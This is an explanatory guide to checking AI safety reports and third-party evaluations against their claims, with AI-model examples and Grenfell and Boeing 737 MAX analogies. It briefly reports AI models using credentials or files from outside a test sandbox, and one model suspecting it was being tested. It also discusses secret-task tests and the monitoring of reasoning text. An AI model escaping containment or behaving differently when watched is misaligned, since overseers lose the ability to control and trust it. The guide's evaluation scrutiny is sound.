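# Selective and Mismatched Evidence in AI Safety Reports and Third-Party Evaluations: How to Check a Report Against Its Claims

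## What safety reports are and how their evidence can mislead

An AI safety report is a published document that uses evidence to support a claim about how safe or dangerous an AI system is. Most are written by the companies that build the systems. Others come from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, and commercial testing firms. The evidence ranges from exam-style questions to simulated break-ins and experiments with volunteers. The claim is usually about harm that has not happened yet, so nobody can check it against the outcome. Readers can judge it only by the evidence and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. That reasoning can lead a careful reader to a false belief even when every sentence in the report is true.

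### The documents and the decisions that rest on them

Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 to document a single machine-learning model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later argued that documentation should cover the whole system, because risk also depends on the data and the product around the model. Today, a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report test results and give the reasons for its release. Some developers still call it a "model card".

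Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 is typical of the longer ones. It covers the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, its hacking skill, its ability to speed up AI research, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves when it operates a computer on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also covers more everyday matters, such as health advice, invented facts, and whether the models obey restrictions. Shorter cards leave a good deal out. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

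A risk report combines several kinds of evidence into an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the threat that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The model would cause harm only if it attempted something harmful and succeeded. Anthropic therefore uses training records, behavioural tests and experience with earlier models to assess whether it would make an attempt, and separately uses evidence about monitoring and computer security to assess whether the attempt would succeed. It then applies both assessments to six pathways to harm, such as poisoning the training data of a later model, and grades how strongly different factors reduce the risk on each, for example as weak or moderate. Anthropic judges the overall risk, rather than calculating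 it, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

In a third-party evaluation, an organization other than the developer does the testing or reviewing. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outside organization can also review the developer's reasoning without running tests. METR (2026) did this for the AI-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and asked questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

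Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to AI developers' evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But the public may not see the same evidence as the evaluators. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

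Decisions about release and safeguards rely on all of these documents. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and it released the model with matching biological safeguards. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Regulators have also begun to rely on outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits.

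Buyers, such as a hospital or a bank that builds a service on someone else's model, also have to decide whether the model is fit for that use. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes. The testing firm Gray Swan built that tracker partly for companies that want to host a model themselves.

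### The vocabulary of a test

Evaluators test a snapshot, or checkpoint, which is a fixed copy of the model saved at one point during training. Because training keeps changing the model, the snapshot may differ from the version customers get. For example, METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, as Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

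Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do through the choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Poor elicitation produces a low score that reflects the evaluator's effort more than the model's ability. The Alignment Risk Update reports that Anthropic tuned the prompts for one test of whether the model could carry out a secret task unnoticed, and that for most tests in that group it did not train the model further to bring out the ability. Elicitation also includes the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that fails a programming task in a single reply may finish it with a scaffold that lets it run the code, read the error and try again.

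A threshold is a score or finding set as the point at which a capability counts as present or a safeguard becomes required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 is the ability to substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A rule-out is a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators often base rule-outs on a comparison with people. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) write in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a score below that of human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A rule-out is harder to support than a finding that a model has a capability, because a single success is enough to show the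 capability, while a failure shows its absence only if the evaluator tried about as hard as a determined user would.

An uplift trial gives people a task relevant to harm and compares those who have a model's help with those who do not. The comparison group makes the trial useful because it shows how people do without the model. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. They were guessing at how they would have done without it, which an uplift trial would measure.

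### Six links from evidence to claim

Six links connect the evidence in a safety report to what a reader ends up believing: the claim, the system tested, the data, the results chosen, the analysis and the wording. Suppose an invented company, Halden, wants to assure the public that the chatbot it sells cannot give a beginner substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. A flaw in any of the six links could make Halden's argument fail.

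1. The claim. Halden announces that the chatbot "poses no meaningful biological risk" and never fixes how much help would count as meaningful. Any score at all is compatible with that.
2. The system tested. Halden tests a snapshot from March that has no access to the web. The chatbot that goes on sale in May has had two more months of training and can search.
3. The data. The test consists of multiple-choice questions from an undergraduate biology course, while the claim concerns work at a laboratory bench.
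4. The results chosen. Halden runs five tests. The chatbot scores below human experts on four of them and above on the fifth, and the report contains the four.
5. The analysis. Four of six volunteers finish a laboratory exercise with the chatbot's help, and two of six finish without it. Halden finds no statistically significant difference and concludes that the chatbot gives no help, although a trial of twelve people cannot tell a doubling from chance.
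6. The wording. On page 90 Halden's scientists write that they found no evidence of substantial help under the conditions they tested. The summary on page 1 reads: "Our tests show that the chatbot cannot help."

The breaks at the system tested and at the data are cases of mismatched evidence, meaning evidence about a different system, population, condition or quantity from the one the claim is about. Doing the other steps well does not fix the mismatch. Even with a flawless statistical analysis of the March snapshot, Halden would learn only about that snapshot. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an evaluator's finding should hold only for the version, uses and conditions examined, and that a new version should prompt a new review.

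Some mismatches between evidence and claims are much easier to see than others. A reader can spot a vague claim or an inflated summary from the report alone. To spot an unsuitable test or a test of the wrong model snapshot, the reader needs a description of what the evaluators did. Many AI reports give little detail about this or about how they got from the scores to the conclusions. An omitted result may leave no trace in the report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if evaluators report it selectively or unclearly.

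### Error, selection and deception

Halden's fifth test could be missing for any of three reasons, and the published report would be the same in each case. An employee may have lost the file. The team may have seen the one bad result and decided the test must be faulty, without asking whether the four good ones were faulty too. Or a manager may have removed the result because it would have delayed the launch.

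In an honest error, such as the lost file, the writers believe what they publish and don't know that something went wrong. Real errors of this kind can have important consequences. Evaluators look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. Anthropic generally avoids training against that text, because a model might learn to keep such signs out of it. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that a technical fault had exposed the text to the code that assigns rewards in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The same fault had affected two earlier models. Anthropic disclosed all this and said it did not know how much the fault had changed the final model's reasoning.

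The team that doubted only the bad result engaged in selective reporting, which means choosing what to publish or stress based on what the results show. A team can do this without lying or meaning to mislead. Outside evaluators do it too. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That standard is reasonable, but it makes a report more favorable unless flattering claims have to meet it too. METR stands by its conclusions, and the public knows it held claims back only because METR disclosed it.

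The manager's deletion is deliberate deception if the manager knew that readers would come to believe something false and wanted them to. Deliberate deception differs from the other two because it depends on what a person knew and intended, and a published report is poor evidence of either. To establish a mismatch, a reader only needs to compare what the authors tested with what they claim.

A case from 2025 shows that a report can use mismatched evidence without any sign that the developer meant to mislead. OpenAI gave its new model o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in a form where the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the test's maker, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier form may therefore have hidden a real gain in a dangerous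 skill. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the easier form for that purpose. Reed and colleagues make clear that OpenAI had stated which form it used and that SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report had come out.

In his review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz goes from pointing out a mismatch between evidence and claim to suggesting a motive for it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling in the pace of its AI research, and Anthropic stated that using the model inside the company did not produce one. Mowshowitz replies that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 re-estimates came out at 2 or more. This objection is good and easy to check, since an interval that contains 2 cannot rule out a doubling. He then calls it plausible that Anthropic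 deliberately weakened the model to stay under the threshold, because the early snapshot had been stronger at AI research. He may be right, but models also change between snapshots for ordinary reasons, and the figures he cites don't show which explanation is correct. The day after the release, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared the threshold met after all, based on what it expected from future models.

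Reports seldom include some of the information that bears on motive. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each of nine topics. How the evaluators were chosen and paid had the lowest average score, 0.15.

Mowshowitz could make his case only because Anthropic and METR had published the numbers. He would have had far less to work with if Anthropic had written only "below the threshold". Systematic comparisons also depend on what developers publish. Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports against a list of good reporting practices and found seven practices that none of the three had followed. They had picked those reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published nothing, or too little to compare, so the comparison recorded no faults for them. The number of known faults therefore depends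 on a developer's openness as well as the quality of its work, which gives developers that watch such counts a reason to publish less. Critics can counter this by crediting candid reporting, as Mowshowitz did when OpenAI plainly reported that its new models had become worse at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules.

### Which results are flattering

When a company makes safety claims, its bias often runs toward low scores, although people tend to assume it favors high ones. Help Net Security reports that in a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The 89.6% figure gives customers who want to find and fix holes in their own software a reason to buy Mythos 5.2. It is also bad news for anyone asking what an attacker could do with the model, and Anthropic limits who may use it without its stricter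 cybersecurity safeguards.

The distortions a reader should look for therefore depend on the claim. When a developer claims that a model is useful, the likely distortions make it look more capable, such as counting the best of many attempts. When the developer claims that a model is harmless, the reader should look for a test that was too easy to fail, because the model had few attempts or no tools, or because a refusal was scored the same as not knowing the answer. The tie between o3 and o1 was reassuring in a safety report, but it would have been embarrassing in an advertisement for o3.

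In tests of how a model behaves, a lower rate of misconduct looks better. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. But it also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Sometimes the same tendency produces both a favorable and an unfavorable result. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

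A mismatch can also work against the developer by making its model look more capable than it is. If METR's early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 was better at AI research than the released model, then METR's results overstate what the released model can do. Any capability ruled out for the stronger snapshot can be ruled out with more confidence for the weaker released model.

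## Write down the claim and what would refute it

A reader can test a safety report's claim only if some result could have shown it to be false. Developers often word their conclusions so loosely that any result would fit. The reader then has to rewrite the conclusion to specify who might misuse the model, what harm they might do, how much help from the model would count, and under what conditions they would get it. The reader can then ask what result would have forced the developer to conclude the opposite.

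Halden could restate its claim that its chatbot "poses no meaningful biological risk" as a prediction that, over eight weeks in a laboratory, biology graduates who use the chatbot as sold, with web search, will grow a harmless stand-in virus at most five percentage points more often than similar people who have only a search engine. An uplift trial could refute this. If 40% of the people with the chatbot succeeded and 15% of the others did, in groups large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, Halden would have to withdraw the claim. Halden might prefer a threshold of ten points to five, but it would have to state its threshold and justify it.

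Developers usually name the actor and the harm but leave the amount of help vague. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a model reaches the biological threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with having no generative AI. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, as BGR quotes it, means "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". Whether a model reaches either level therefore depends on what the developer counts as significant or meaningful.

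OpenAI gave two reasons for placing its model o3 below the High level for cybersecurity, and test results could have refuted only one of them. The first reason in the *o3 and o4-mini system card* is that the models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. o3 solved 59% of the challenges when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI did not state what share would have been sufficient, so no score could have refuted this reason. The second reason is that neither model could complete a simulated attack on a realistic network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. A single success without that code would have refuted it.

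### Strong scores and an unexplained conclusion

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 blog post on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain how their evaluation results showed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, even though the models' biology and cybersecurity scores often looked strong. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* had similarly questioned what evidence showed that o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, could not help novices with hands-on laboratory work, since OpenAI was still developing the test that would study this directly. The answer mattered because a "high" rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

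One of Stein-Perlman's examples is OpenAI's evaluation of o3's biology capabilities. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet reached the High level. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained how it had determined where that threshold was or what result would have changed its mind. He added that o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three.

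He overstated the scores. On a set of 350 virology questions, o3 beat the human average of 40%. But OpenAI also gave its models 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols that contained serious errors, and compared the answers with those of 19 PhD scientists. Every o3 and o4-mini model scored below the experts' consensus answer (54%), and all but one scored below the median expert (42%). The exception was a version of o3 that could browse the web and that OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests. On the remaining test, which asked about know-how that people rarely write down, no o3 or o4-mini model beat the consensus score of 80%, though they all beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%.

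The results were therefore mixed, and OpenAI could have based an argument on the protocol questions. It could have written that a model cannot get a novice through the work if it is worse than the experts' consensus at correcting laboratory errors, and that a score above 54% would have overturned this conclusion. Critics could then have replied, for example, that a novice may gain a lot from an adviser who falls short of that standard. OpenAI did not make this argument or any other, so Stein-Perlman's main criticism holds despite his mistake about the scores.

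His example from Google concerns the same kind of weapon. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Google's threshold because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". That reason doesn't match the threshold, which is significant help. A model that got a novice past most of the hard stages, most of the time, might still fail to do so "consistently or completely". Google had also found that the model gave accurate and detailed technical help, could lower barriers at several stages, and offered some help beyond what searching would provide.

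Experts had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google published results only for six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. He could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Google's cybersecurity section was more informative. Google sets an alert level well below each threshold. It disclosed that the model had reached one of the cybersecurity alert levels and that Google would test more often as a result. Stein-Perlman accepted that the cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest the model was not dangerous, but noted that Google had not published the thresholds.

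One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought very high thresholds were defensible, because the tests use short, self-contained tasks and so overstate how useful a model is in long projects that need memory and learning on the job. That is a linking assumption that an uplift trial lasting weeks could test, but the companies had not stated it themselves. Another commenter, who was using Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, blamed the low cybersecurity scores on weak elicitation. A third asked who decides what a good evaluation is. The developer can decide, if it commits before testing to what each result would mean. Stein-Perlman asked for little more than that. He wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

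### Saturated tests

Anthropic did much of this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It explained that most of its dangerous-capability tests are rule-out tests, which measure a skill that a dangerous model would need. If the model lacks the skill, Anthropic can rule out the danger. If the model has the skill, Anthropic does not conclude that it is dangerous, because the skill may not be enough. The test can then no longer rule out the danger, and evaluators call it saturated.

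Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass a virology quiz. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 9% (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10)). If it passes, the chance rises only to 52% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)). A developer that publishes only the pass has told the reader almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous, and still needs to give a reason for its conclusion.

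For Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that its automated biology tests for the higher of two weapons thresholds were "largely saturated" and no longer gave a meaningful signal for ruling the capability out. On one set of questions about unusual biological engineering, the model scored 60%, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset. It passed the rule-out level on all six computational biology tasks, which no earlier Claude model had done. Most of the automated tests of AI research had saturated too. In one, the model had to speed up the training code for a small language model. Anthropic had set the threshold at a fourfold speedup, and Opus 4.6 achieved 34-fold.

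Anthropic instead used uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model. For AI research, it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It kept the old scores in the card "for completeness" but labeled them as saturated, so readers know not to count them as support.

A developer may also leave out a verdict it gave in an earlier report. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic declared a biology test called LAB-Bench saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test and did not mention the earlier verdict. A reader can catch this only by comparing the new report with the previous model's report.

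### Claims about safeguards

A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can argue instead that its safeguards make the model safe to release. In 2025 the leading companies began to do this for biology. In May, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities and released it with stronger protections. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reported that in June OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the High level. When OpenAI released an agent that could use a computer, it wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" of High capability but would take a precautionary approach. Google DeepMind and xAI made similar concessions about their most powerful models.

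The change made weak capability tests less dangerous. A developer that wrongly rules out a capability releases the model without safeguards the model needs, while one that wrongly assumes the capability is there only adds unnecessary safeguards. The change also affected what evidence a reader should ask for. Scores on virology questions hardly matter once the developer concedes that the model may know enough. The developer now has to show that people cannot get the dangerous help through the public service, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards.

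Claims about safeguards and security also need rewriting. "Our safeguards are robust" could become "A person with basic biology training who tries for a month cannot get usable instructions for making a known pathogen from the public service." One tester who succeeds would refute that. A claim about protection against model theft has to specify which attackers it covers. In 2025 Anthropic described itself as protected against organized cybercrime groups and corporate spies, but its security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that run the model. Theft by such an insider would have been disastrous but would not have refuted the claim.

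Some of the research that companies announce in this context still concerns capability. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes both realistic attacks by biology experts on the company's safeguards and laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless tasks with a model's help. The attacks could refute a claim about safeguards. The laboratory studies could show how much damage a failed safeguard would allow, but they could not show that the safeguard works.

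Tests of safeguards also saturate, and the resulting scores make a model look safe while providing little information. OpenAI wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes in safety. A model can refuse nearly every blunt request on a fixed list and still comply when someone rewords a request fifty times.

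### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Developers also cite public benchmarks for truthfulness, ethics or bias as evidence that a model is safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on this dimension as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and computed the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking.

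Several safety benchmarks turned out to largely measure general capability. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, had an 82% correlation with capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had an 81% correlation. By comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had a 67.5% correlation on average. Other safety benchmarks behaved differently. Resistance to sycophancy had a −67% correlation with capability, meaning that more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

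Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. If a developer credits its safety work for a higher TruthfulQA score, the reader should ask whether a larger model with no extra safety work would have scored as well. If so, the score is weak evidence that the safety work helped, though the new model may really repeat fewer falsehoods. This objection doesn't apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, where a score that rises with general ability may correctly indicate greater danger.

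Questions within the same benchmark can give different kinds of evidence. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, leave out the facts needed for an answer, so a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. Others supply those facts and mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37% with general capabilities, compared with 77% for the others. The benchmark's creators had included the easier questions as a contrast, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure. Anthropic still included BBQ in its Opus 4.6 system card in 2026, and readers of any BBQ result should check whether it covers the ambiguous questions.

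The correlations come from 2024 models that ranged from very small to fairly large. Across so wide a range, differences in general ability can outweigh all others, so the correlations may be lower among today's leading models. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark whose scores were random noise would also have one. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability.

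### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6 and state weapons programs

Developers that concede a model has reached one level of capability usually rule out the next. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it requires for a model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It also judged that the model did not cross "CBRN-4", its threshold for a model that could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. A reader can break that judgment into four parts, using the trial with the clearest numbers.

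| Part | What it is for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Claim | A moderately resourced state program would not get substantially further toward a biological weapon with Opus 4.6 than without it. |
| Evidence | PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. |
| Linking assumption | A state team would make similar mistakes and would not be able to find and fix them. |
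| Refuting result | Anthropic drew its line at 1.8 failures. A lower average would have removed this support for the rule-out, without proving that the model had the capability. |

The linking assumption is the weakest part. The participants had three days and wrote their protocols on paper, whereas a state program would have months and could find bad steps by testing them in laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and how capabilities translate into real-world risk, partly because it could not get restricted information, and that the rule-out was less clear than it would like.

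The refuting result also fits the claim poorly. The claim is about the difference the model makes, but Anthropic based its threshold only on how well the assisted group did. It reported that participants with a model made significantly fewer critical failures, so the model helped. The conclusion holds only if help doesn't count as "substantial" until the protocols are nearly free of critical errors. A threshold based on the difference between the assisted group and the other group would have tested the claim more directly.

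Anthropic did this better in another trial, in which 20 PhD molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows. It wrote down beforehand that it would look for a significant difference between participants with the model and those without, and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers may disagree with requiring full success, but they can see exactly which result would have counted against Anthropic.

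Just before its conclusion, Anthropic also mentioned that Opus 4.6 had been slightly less helpful in the virus trial than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 critical failures. That comparison is poor evidence about the threshold, because a model can be weaker than another and still be unsafe, and because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. The virus trial supports the claim that experts with three days and the help of Opus 4.6 still wrote protocols with errors serious enough to make them fail, which is narrower than the claim about state programs.

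## Check that the system tested is the system in use

After writing down the claim, a reader should check whether the evaluators tested the system it describes. The model's name does little to identify that system, because "Claude Opus 4.6" can mean the version on sale, an earlier snapshot or a copy without safety training. Any of these can run with or without a search engine, and think for a few seconds or for much longer. Developers also keep changing a model and its surrounding software after release. A reader should compare the test with real use on six points.

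| What to compare | A common mismatch | Effect on measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The evaluators test an early snapshot, or a variant that nobody can buy. | Either way. Unfinished training tends to lower the score, and tuning for the test raises it. |
| Safeguards | The model refuses during the test, but a determined user could get round the refusals. | Too low |
| Tools and scaffold | The model answers from memory, but users let it search and run code. | Too low |
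| Reasoning effort | The evaluators use a low setting, but users can pay for a higher one. | Too low |
| Number of attempts | The model gets one try, but a user can try repeatedly and keep the best result. | Too low |
| Later updates | The developer adds tools or more training after the test. | Usually too low |

Most of these mismatches make the model look weaker, but some can make it look stronger, for example when a developer reports a score that took more computing than any customer will pay for.

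It is harder to predict which way a mismatch will skew the results of behavior tests. A model tested without tools has few ways to do damage, so a low rate of misconduct may reflect a lack of opportunity. But safeguards added after the test can make the released system safer than the results suggest.

Some of these details, such as the effort setting, take only a few words to report. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 four effort settings, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default. A score for "Opus 4.6" that omits the setting could describe any of four rather different products.

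### Kingspan's K15 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers have also relied on tests of an earlier design, and official inquiries have documented in detail how this happened. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), which followed the 2017 fire that killed 72 people in the London tower, examined K15, a foam insulation board made by Kingspan. Builders had used very little K15 on the tower, but the Inquiry examined it because of how Kingspan had tested and sold it for other tall buildings.

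In May 2005 the testing body BRE fire-tested a full-size section of wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation. The wall appeared to meet the criteria for use on buildings over 18 metres tall. BRE tested the wall as a whole, so the result applied only to walls with the same components in the same arrangement. Kingspan had used non-combustible outer boards that nobody would install on a real building, hoping they could represent any non-combustible panel.

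In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and manufacturing process and perforated its foil facing. The foil's maker had already warned that the holes could let gases from the burning foam escape and ignite. Kingspan sold the new board under the old name, did not tell the market about the changes, and kept citing the 2005 test.

The new K15 did badly in fire tests. In December 2007 a full-size test had to stop early because the flames threatened the laboratory, and the Kingspan employee who organized the company's fire tests described a "raging inferno". Three more walls failed in 2008. Two Kingspan managers later argued that the test rated whole walls, so some other component might have been at fault. That is a fair point, but it also means Kingspan should not have told customers that a wall's success was evidence for K15. Kingspan also had a more direct comparison of the old and new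 foam, in which the new one caught fire sooner and gave off twice the heat.

Kingspan withdrew the 2005 report in October 2020. ITV News' *Insulation product used on Grenfell Tower failed 2007 fire test, inquiry hears* (2020) reports that the company told the Inquiry the board made in 2005 "would not be representative" of the one it had sold since 2006. In its submission the following month, Kingspan (2020) admitted shortcomings in the 2005 test and two from 2014, but argued that later tests had supported its claims. Those tests could not have justified what it told a builder in 2010, because no wall with the new K15 was classified as meeting the criteria until June 2015. The Inquiry rejected the explanation that Kingspan had made a mistake and concluded that it had acted deliberately. It also found that in one of the 2014 tests Kingspan had used a trial version of the board that was not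 in commercial production, and had then relied on the result to sell the standard one.

The design of the Boeing 737 MAX changed while the regulator was still assessing the aircraft. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down. On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

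Boeing did not keep the safety documents up to date with the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of technical experts from several aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not given the FAA full details of when MCAS would act and how far it could push the nose down, and had not updated the technical details during certification. Reuters quoted the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA.

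The FAA had planned to approve the stabilizer system's safety analysis in-house, but in December 2016 it delegated that approval to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft three months later. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In its review, the FAA (2022) listed the software's authority over the stabilizer as one of the safety issues.

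Boeing's engineers could have analyzed the first version of MCAS perfectly and still missed the danger of the second. AI developers can make the same mistake without retraining a model. Switching on search, for example, would let Halden's chatbot do more than it could in the test. A reader should look for the date of the test, the dates of later changes, and a statement of which changes would make the developer test again. Kingspan's customers could not have checked this, because the company had hidden the change from them.

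### Llama 4 and o3

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place. But the model on LMArena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation, and developers could not download it. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

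Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, that this one was tuned for chat and also did well on LMArena, and that developers could now customize the released model. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. Meta's announcement described the variant as experimental, so it made no false statement about the score. But it reported the score while launching a different model, and many readers would assume the score was for the released model. How Meta chose this variant from those it had tried is a separate problem of selection.

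OpenAI's o3 also scored lower after its release. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had solved more than about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the released model, and it solved about 10%.

Epoch suggested several possible reasons for the difference in results. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those of the model shown in December. OpenAI had said in December that the high score came from a setting that used a lot of computing power.

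The change of problems could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved. If the 290 problems included all of those 180, and o3 failed every new one, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%. The rest of the drop must come from the model, the scaffold, the computing budget or chance, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

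In both cases the scores were real, but they came from systems that the public could not use. The scores were presented as evidence of ability, so the mismatches made the models look more capable.

### How much a better scaffold can change a result

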